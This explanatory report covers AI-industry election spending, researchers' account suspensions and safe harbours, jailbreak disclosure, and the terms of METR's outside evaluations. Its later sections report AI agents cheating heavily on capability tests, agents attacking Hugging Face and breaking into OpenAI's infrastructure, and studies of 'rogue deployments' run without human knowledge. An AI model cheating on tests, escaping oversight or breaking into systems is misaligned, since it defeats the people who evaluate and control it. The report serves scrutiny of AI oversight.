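The policy advertising arm is a nonprofit called Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. It has run advertisements asking Congress for a single national standard. In May 2026 WIRED reported that marketing agencies were offering influencers sums such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the nonprofit's message that Chinese AI was a threat. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the reporter, Taylor Lorenz, knew about the campaign because someone had offered her money to join it.

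Leading the Future says it wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". In practice, its main demand is preemption, meaning a federal law that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. It opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", a phrase that is open to interpretation. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose it, told Reuters that some industry leaders only "pay lip service to regulation". This is also an accusation about motive, but voters can check it against the candidates the network supports.

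The network's donors give some reason to doubt the accusation of regulatory capture. OpenAI is as much an incumbent as Anthropic, so if AI rules reliably protected incumbents, OpenAI's president would have had little reason to spend $25 million opposing strict ones. He may have expected the rules to hurt OpenAI, or thought they were bad for the country.

### OpenAI and Brockman's donation

OpenAI says it has never given money to a super PAC. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company said that the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future was personal and that OpenAI neither directed the group nor had visibility into its operations. It also said that no outside political group spoke for it, and that such groups should not use astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement.

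Super PACs have to disclose their donors, and no filing described in the coverage shows a donation from OpenAI itself. The nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders have to rely on the denial OpenAI gave to WIRED. Obsolete also describes a text message in which the nonprofit's director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder, which OpenAI denied. The text is weak evidence, since Leamer may have been using the company's name to mean its president.

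The claim of complete separation is harder to accept. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies. WIRED reported that Lehane helped set the group up, though he said he was no longer involved in its daily work or its decisions. Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Although OpenAI's president funded the group and another executive helped start it, it is inaccurate to call it OpenAI's super PAC.

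The distinction did not much reassure OpenAI's staff. They questioned Lehane about the group at a meeting in May, and some gave money to the other side, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026). Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, saw the donations as an encouraging sign that employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

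In September the Brockmans backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) attributes the change to the staff backlash. If so, employees got the donors to withdraw money, which the group's outside critics had not done.

### The campaign over Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, as its first target. Bores had written the RAISE Act, a state bill that set safety requirements for developers of the most advanced AI. He was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in the middle of Manhattan, where the district is so Democratic that the winner of the primary was almost certain to win the general election.

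Weigel (2025) argued in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was not close to being the front-runner and that the attack helped his campaign. Bores told Weigel that he appreciated the group's directness.

Think Big went on to spend about $8.2 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used federal records to calculate that the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million on the race, which would put Public First's spending closer to $13 million. By either count, Public First outspent Think Big by more than half. The race accounted for about 42% of the two networks' spending on that year's primaries.

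Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

The gap was four points, so $8.2 million in hostile advertising could have decided the race. But the retiring congressman and the governor also endorsed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million to help him, as Jewish Insider reported in *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). The same report says that the AI spending raised Bores's profile. It is unclear whether Bores would have done better without Leading the Future's attack, because he would have faced fewer hostile advertisements but probably also had less money behind him and been less well known.

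Leading the Future also gained little in policy from the result, because Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group may have cared more about deterring other lawmakers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, said the group wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out", as quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. A legislator in another state might well notice that writing an AI bill can bring $8 million in attack advertisements and even more money in support.

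### The pro-regulation money and the November results

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in 2025 to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, about half of what it had raised by the time of Scripps News's report. According to Sledge, Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs.

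The condition restricts less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's gift pays for lobbying and staff, other donors' money can go to campaigns. Anthropic the company openly funds Public First's network, while OpenAI the company denies funding Leading the Future's. Anyone who discounts Leading the Future because of Brockman should therefore discount Public First at least as much. Meta has gone further than either company by launching its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation.

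Guardrails Alliance is smaller and more combative. It raises money from AI-industry employees and from two unions of teachers and professors, and spends it opposing candidates Leading the Future supports. Its stated goal is to "make AI money politically toxic".

The table shows the results a few days after the election on 3 November 2026, when a few races were still undecided. The figure for Public First's spending comes from the group itself.

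| Group | Main funders | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, the Brockmans | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and others | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, two unions | Over $1 million | All 5 general-election targets lost |

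Counts of direct campaign spending alone are much lower. Gage gives $27.9 million for the groups favouring lighter regulation and $44.4 million for those favouring stricter rules. The larger totals probably include transfers and issue advertisements.

Leading the Future has the better success rate, mainly because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Gage found that it lost all three of the competitive general-election races it picked, including a Senate race in South Carolina. Some of the winners it supported do not share its aims. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

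Most of the Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans lost, as one would expect in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. As Gage warns, the Democratic gains also make Guardrails Alliance's perfect record less impressive, since most of its targets were Republicans.

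Both networks had largely withdrawn from direct spending on candidates by the autumn. Sledge calculated that only 5% of that spending went to contested general-election races. Voters had turned against data centres and were worried about their jobs, and an endorsement from the AI industry could harm a candidate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Bores calling an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign".

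### The AI-written news site

Leading the Future aimed its election spending at candidates, but an episode in the spring of 2026 involved the industry's critics directly. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted written answers for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who could find no reporter by that name.

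Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, ran the site's 94 articles through an AI-text detector, which classed 69% as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Such detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also found better evidence in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser, which included a button for generating a story draft and fields for an "AI interviewer". Johnston is a committed opponent of the industry's political groups, but anyone could have inspected the same code.

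About 15% of the articles concerned AI, and some attacked critics. One targeted John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on AI risk, for saying on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the danger. The article listed the clients of a video firm he ran. It said that Acutus had contacted each of them to ask whether they would keep working with him, and that one had privately indicated it no longer did. It was fair to criticise Sherman's remark, but contacting his clients put his income at risk.

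Johnston linked the site to Leading the Future through several steps. The president of Novus, a public relations firm, promoted Acutus articles. Novus listed the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive, Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Johnston presented the connection as an inference, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called it "not a smoking gun".

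In a reply quoted by Obsolete, Leading the Future said it had not known of Acutus and did not use it, but that a vendor appeared to have done so without its knowledge. It said it had stopped working with the vendor. Whether the group ordered or paid for any article remains unproven, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did.

### How election money reaches researchers

The election spending targeted legislators and candidates, so its effect on researchers is indirect, unlike that of closing an account or cancelling an evaluation. An advertisement against Bores could make some researchers reluctant to advise a politician, but this is a guess, and the heavy spending on the other side may have encouraged others.

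The more likely route is through the law. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, relied on California's SB 53. If Congress overrode state laws like SB 53 without imposing similar duties, a watchdog could still say a company had broken its promises, but could no longer ask California's attorney general to enforce them.

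## Terms of service, account suspension and safe harbours

Most independent tests depend on a customer account, and to open one a researcher must accept the company's terms of service. These include a usage policy, which typically forbids requests for help with weapons or malicious software, requests for hate speech or abusive images, and attempts to defeat the model's safeguards.

An outside safety researcher can only find out whether a model complies with forbidden requests by making them, and checking a company's figures takes many requests. Suppose a developer claims that its model complies with fewer than 1% of a certain kind of dangerous request. Even if the model refuses every time, the researcher has to make about 300 requests to be 95% confident that the claim is true, and to the company this looks like a customer repeatedly asking for something forbidden.

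*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The companies wrote these terms to deter malicious users, but the terms also let them close safety researchers' accounts, often without giving a reason.

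### From a flag to a lawsuit

Enforcement often starts with software that scans requests and answers for signs of misuse. In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described using both automated systems and human reviewers, and said that violations could lead to warnings, suspension or a ban. Both kinds of review involve guessing why someone made a request.

Users whose accounts are suspended may never learn why. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese report, describes a security researcher known as log4j who said in October 2026 that OpenAI had disabled his ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". He had recently posted about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, and he said he had not used OpenAI's products to find or exploit flaws. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what activity led to the ban. It may have banned him for legitimate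 research, by mistake, or for something he did not mention.

Losing an account stops the researcher's project and any other work that relied on the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney, which suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot judge how many suspensions were reasonable. They did describe the case of their co-author Reid Southen, an artist. He reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Without refunds, repeated suspensions soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on email addresses and credit cards make it hard to open a new account.

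In early 2024, only three of the seven companies in the paper had a visible appeals process. By October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accepted appeals, but according to Kiến Thức they had published no common deadline for decisions. A Claude user has to log in to the locked account, if that still works, to reach the appeal form. A restriction on Gemini can extend to the user's whole Google account.

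A company could also sue. Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, though to win much money the company would have to show that the breach caused it losses. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, allows civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the second category to people who get into parts of a computer that are closed to them, which doesn't fit a customer asking a chatbot forbidden questions very well. Opening a new account after a ban may be riskier, because the company has already withdrawn its permission.

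In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy binds prosecutors but not companies, and it was written with ordinary software in mind. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

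Copyright law adds another uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company might argue that its model's safeguards are such a measure. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in 2023 it received a petition to exempt researchers who investigate bias in generative AI. The Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption from section 1201 would not solve them. The refusal left researchers without a guarantee that section 1201 does not apply to them.

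Longpre and colleagues cited no case of an AI developer suing a safety researcher. The closest example was OpenAI's argument, in its defence against a copyright lawsuit from the New York Times, that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. A company may well treat a newspaper that is suing it more harshly than it would treat a university, but even a small legal risk can deter researchers.

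### Two promises

If the Copyright Office was right, researchers mostly need a promise from the companies, or a law requiring one. Longpre and colleagues had asked for two promises earlier that year.

A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue. The company would treat good-faith testing as authorised under the hacking law, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any of its terms that forbade the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. In return, the researcher would report flaws promptly, respect other users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. No company can promise immunity from prosecution, and in some places generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose.

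A company that kept this promise could still close a researcher's account, so the paper also proposed a technical safe harbour. Under it, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to someone independent, and would get the account back if the appeal succeeded.

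None of the seven companies offered a full legal safe harbour when the researchers compared their policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised to protect traditional security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety. The link between criticism and a change in company practice is clearer here than in most cases because the researchers saw the wording before and after, though they thought the new wording was ambiguous. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

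Anthropic and Meta had also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought changing this was the most important part of a legal safe harbour. Researchers most need protection after finding something the company would rather keep quiet, which is also when the company has most reason to decide that they acted in bad faith. The clause can deter researchers even if the company never abuses it, because they can't know in advance how the company will use it.

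The companies can fairly reply that somebody has to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, and that some people who find flaws threaten to publish them unless they are paid. If researchers could certify their own good faith, a company's promise not to sue would also protect extortionists. But the company could define good faith in writing and let a court settle disagreements.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is roughly of this kind. HackerOne (2026) began offering this standard wording to its customers in January, and a company that adopts it promises protection only for tests of its own systems. The statement defines good faith as testing in a way designed to avoid harm and using the results primarily to make the system or its users safer. Refusing to hand over findings without payment may disqualify a researcher. The wording does not make the company the sole judge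 of good faith.

Even this text, which exempts researchers from some terms of service "on a limited basis", does not explicitly promise to keep their accounts open. Its definition of good faith may also be too narrow to cover some critics. Southen's work on plagiarism, for example, was arguably meant to benefit other artists rather than the system or its users.

### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw still has to report it to somebody who can fix it. The 2024 group returned to this problem a year later, as part of a larger group of 34 authors. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel et al., 2025) explains that a flaw in one company's model often exists in other companies' models too, yet researchers tend to report it to one developer or to nobody.

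"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" (2025) proposes a standard report form that gives the system's name, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. If a flaw appears only in some answers, the researcher should also report how often it appears. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every affected company and publish it after a delay. Developers would offer a safe harbour and widen their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws but mostly covered only security.

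Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced FLARE-AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It is a website where anyone can report an AI flaw by answering as few as six questions. They built it after surveying twelve existing reporting systems, which collected different information and rarely shared reports with one another. They also consulted developers including Anthropic and Google. When it launched in July 2026, the site was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and reporters had to send most reports themselves.

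A better reporting form does not oblige a company to respond. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the research programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. He included evidence that the model would give step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). xAI may have fixed the problem without telling him. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record that a company knew about a danger could later help somebody who sues it.

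### What the companies promise in late 2026

Of the five large developers in the table below, OpenAI makes the broadest promise. Its bug bounty rules include a safe harbour for "model issues research" that follows the rules, although it pays nothing for jailbreaks. OpenAI says these rules override its other agreements where they conflict, which matters because its usage policy forbids much of the same testing. Researchers must keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. It is unclear whether this applies to jailbreaks, which OpenAI does not count as security vulnerabilities.

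In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate safety programme that offers outsiders money for reporting some other safety problems, such as text planted by an attacker that reliably takes over a user's AI agent. Jailbreaks are again out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns that researchers must apply to join.

Anthropic says in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that it will not take legal action over good-faith research into its websites and software. The policy excludes red teaming and "adversarial testing of our models". Yet Anthropic also invites people to email it about jailbreaks, so a researcher may be reporting a test that the safe harbour does not protect. Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" who acted in good faith, a clause that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. It used the same words in the bounty rules it posted on HackerOne in May 2026, and HackerOne's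 entry for those rules does not show that Anthropic had adopted the new AI safe harbour.

Both companies pay for jailbreaks that could help somebody build a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers must first be accepted and sign an NDA, and the company grades their findings by criteria the researchers cannot see. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) explains that jailbreaks could have more serious consequences as models become more capable.

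Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks that help with hacking. In 2026 an alleged jailbreak of this kind led the US government to get Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model suspended within days of launch. Anthropic then opened an unpaid channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing an NDA. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic's channel for biological and chemical risks stayed closed. The timing fits that explanation, but Anthropic may also have judged that a leaked jailbreak would do more harm in biology.

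Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers that people report them through the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it. Gleave would gain from better channels because he runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, but anyone can repeat this check.

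| Company | What it promises | Research covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No legal action | Security of its websites and software, but not attacks on its models | Anthropic, at its sole discretion |
| Google | Nothing for jailbreak research | Its reporting programme takes conventional security flaws | Google |
| Meta | In 2024, a limited safe harbour | Security and privacy flaws, including leaks of training data, but not jailbreaks | Meta, at its sole discretion in the 2024 wording |
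| OpenAI | A safe harbour | Security flaws and "model issues research" that follows its rules | OpenAI, whose rules mention no outside reviewer |
| xAI | Nothing for jailbreak research | Its bounty takes conventional security flaws | xAI |

### Models that most people cannot use

A safe harbour does not help a researcher who cannot get an account. In 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that gives trusted defenders, people who protect software from attack, first access to its most capable models and tools for cybersecurity. OpenAI's reason is that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from somebody fixing a program or somebody planning to break into it. OpenAI also says that earlier restrictions got in the way of good-faith work, and the pilot is probably an improvement for defenders who qualify.

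A researcher who wants to check OpenAI's safety claims has a weaker case for admission to the pilot, which is meant for people who defend software. Without a partnership, the researcher has to wait for a wider release and test the public version, which may have stricter safeguards. The results may not apply to the version that partners have been using. Outsiders also cannot repeat a partner's test, whether the reported result is alarming or reassuring. Older models are a partial substitute, since flaws often carry over from one model to another, but they cannot be used to measure abilities that only the new model has.

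Researchers can apply for special access, but the company controls that too. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI selects and commissions a network of outside red teamers, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Several companies have had programmes that give researchers free credits or deeper access. Researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped, and said applicants without connections might never hear back. They conceded that understaffing might explain some of the silence. The sample was informal and included only people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up earlier.

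As a result, researchers in 2024 concentrated on OpenAI's models, which were popular and easy to access, and on Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and run without an account that anyone could suspend. A company that releases its model for download therefore exposes itself to more criticism than one that keeps its model closed, even if the closed model is worse.

### Telling researchers from impostors

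Companies have good reason not to believe everyone who claims to be a researcher. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked several users whose activity resembled bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One had reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the US, using an automatically generated account. Another wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can be legitimate, and Anthropic did not know what these people intended. It blocked them because they combined sensitive biology with efforts to hide what they were doing.

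They were using Claude for biology, not testing its safety. But if a model answers a harmful request, a safety tester gets the same dangerous information as an attacker.

Simply asking users whether they are researchers would not work. Suppose a company's software flags 1,000 accounts, of which 20 belong to safety researchers. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to keep an account, most of the other 980 users would soon make the same claim.

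Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that researchers register before they start, giving their names, institution, topics and timetable. When the software flags an account, the company would look for a registration and could suspend the account if it found none. Otherwise, it would check that the institution is recognised, that the forbidden requests match the stated topic and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.

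Registration would be easy for an honest researcher, but an impostor would have to fake a university post or misuse a real one. The users Anthropic blocked could hardly have registered without giving up the concealment they relied on. Registration would not stop a malicious scientist at a respected institution.

Critics would also have to tell the company what they were looking for before they found it. The company could then fix that one fault, or prepare its reply, before anyone published. Registration would favour people at established institutions. Southen's suspension is the paper's main example of the problem, but the paper lists no institution for him, so he might not have qualified for the solution it proposes.

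Independent vetting would deal with some of this. A university or nonprofit would decide which researchers get access, and the company would hold it responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers seeking Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues propose starting with the network around the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing power with researchers. The company would no longer choose its critics individually, but they acknowledge that it might still choose which organisations to trust and leave out hostile ones. An organisation held responsible for misuse may also turn down risky projects, including some of the most useful ones.

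The remaining option is to review cases after the event. Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not help malicious users, because anyone who broke the rules would lose its protection. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come afterwards anyway, but less so for accounts, because a company cannot take back a dangerous answer and an impostor can keep asking while the account stays open. The proposal partly allows for this, since a company that still had doubts could suspend a registered researcher first and then explain the decision to their institution. An appeal would take perhaps 30 days, which could cause the researcher to miss a conference deadline but is better than no response.

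How strictly a company should check that someone is a researcher depends on what an impostor could gain. An impostor gains little from tests of bias, plagiarism or offensive language, so a company could leave the account open and review the case later. For tests involving biological weapons, it makes sense to vet people first, even though this will shut out some honest researchers. Anthropic's general policy does not make this distinction, and its safe harbour covers neither tests for racist jokes nor tests for weapons advice.

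## Confidentiality and redaction in outside evaluations

An evaluator with a contract can ask a model questions that its usage rules forbid without losing an account, and can see unreleased models and complete chains of thought, which customers never see. In exchange, the evaluator accepts limits on what it may publish. The two sides usually agree on those limits before the evaluator has found anything, so neither knows which findings it will be unable to publish.

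METR opens many of its reports with a note on the terms it worked under, which makes its contracts unusually easy to compare.

### From negotiation to publication

An evaluation starts with a negotiation over what the evaluator will examine and what access it will get. The company can refuse the evaluation or narrow the question. The evaluator can reject a bad offer, but then it has nothing to report. In 2025 METR reviewed how OpenAI was testing gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model for anyone to download. According to METR, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not examine whether releasing the model was a good idea.

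An evaluator loses most of its bargaining power when it signs an NDA. It can complain publicly about the terms before signing, but afterwards it may learn something alarming and have no right to tell anyone. METR was in this position in 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center and tested early versions of GPT-4. It later wrote that it had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies involved, and that nobody should regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude.

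An outside evaluator designs its own tests, but the company decides which models and data the evaluator can use and how long it has. The GPT-4 testers, for example, could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

The evaluator then reports privately to the company, and the work is often most useful at this stage. METR made 17 recommendations on gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. The company also learns from the private report what the public is likely to read, while it may still have time to prevent publication.

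The company reviews the draft before publication, and its rights vary widely. A right of approval lets it hold back the whole report, while a right of redaction lets it remove particular information. A company with only a right to notice can point out errors, but the evaluator can ignore its comments.

A small redaction can matter if it removes evidence about an important point. In the gpt-oss review, METR compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR agreed, mentioned the removal in a footnote and said its conclusions had not changed. The removed passage concerned whether OpenAI had clear criteria for rating a model's risk as "High", the only one of METR's six most urgent recommendations that OpenAI had not fully met. OpenAI may have been applying an ordinary rule about drafts,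 but readers lost evidence about that recommendation.

An evaluator can refuse to publish a report if it thinks redactions have made the report misleading, though a strict NDA may prevent the evaluator from explaining why.

### Approval, silent exit and a one-week window

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, raw chains of thought and answers to a questionnaire.

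METR tried to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither estimate reliable. It still concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

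METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. If the shared scores were still confidential, OpenAI could have blocked METR's reassuring conclusion or an alarming one, and it would have had more reason to block an alarming one. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The communications team's role is also a little odd, since lawyers and engineers are better placed to spot a trade secret, though the team may have just wanted to know in advance what the report would say.

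A month earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study done on better terms. It covers the AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR asked whether these agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

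None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. Each got a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. But each company decided which of its non-public information METR could use, and a company that had not yet approved any could leave the study without METR telling anyone.

When companies can leave an evaluation without readers being told, the results can be distorted even if every published sentence is true. Suppose 20 of 100 companies would get an alarming report, and half of those 20 leave. Readers then see alarming results for 10 of the remaining 90 companies, or 11%, so the problem looks about half as common as it is. Readers of METR's study know that four companies stayed, but cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left.

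METR also wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgement. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Companies also removed some interesting supporting details. METR did not flag every removal, because it had promised to flag only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

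Dropping a claim that one cannot defend is ordinary good editing, but METR may have demanded more evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and so gave up the kind of pressure that the Gender Shades audit had created.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, had a different weakness, its narrow scope. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and looked mostly at the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's internal investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore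 describe how the agents had behaved that week, but could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

OpenAI's staff disagreed about these limits. According to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, warned that METR would not get enough access. Still, METR made a bold choice in naming Greenblatt as one of its investigators, since Greenblatt had publicly called for an inquiry.

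One week may cover only a small part of what happened. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. That number is an allegation, but METR's terms did not let it check whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern.

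The table compares these three evaluations with METR's October arrangement at Anthropic.

| Term | Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Hugging Face inquiry (August 2026) | Anthropic (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Best internal models, raw chains of thought, private company data | Two versions of the model, raw chains of thought, a questionnaire | Six days on site | Laptops, offices and internal systems, but not architectures |
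| Scope | Risks from internal agents over one month | Mainly the model's capabilities | Agents' behaviour, mostly over one week | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Payment to METR | None | None | None | None |
| Redaction | Any non-public information about the company | Review for confidential information | Yes, with important cases noted | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
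| Company approval | Only for its own non-public information | Yes | METR's summary mentions only redaction | No |
| Company's right to withdraw | Yes, silently, before approving its information | Could block conclusions that used non-public information | Voluntary inquiry | Voluntary arrangement |

METR does not accept payment for this work, though companies have given it access and tokens (computing credit for using their models), according to METR's *Featured Research*. It doesn't need the money. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

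### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluations in September 2026, but the terms proved difficult to negotiate. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks, according to a person familiar with them. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

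The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

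Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier would get less information but, like METR, could publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in this tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

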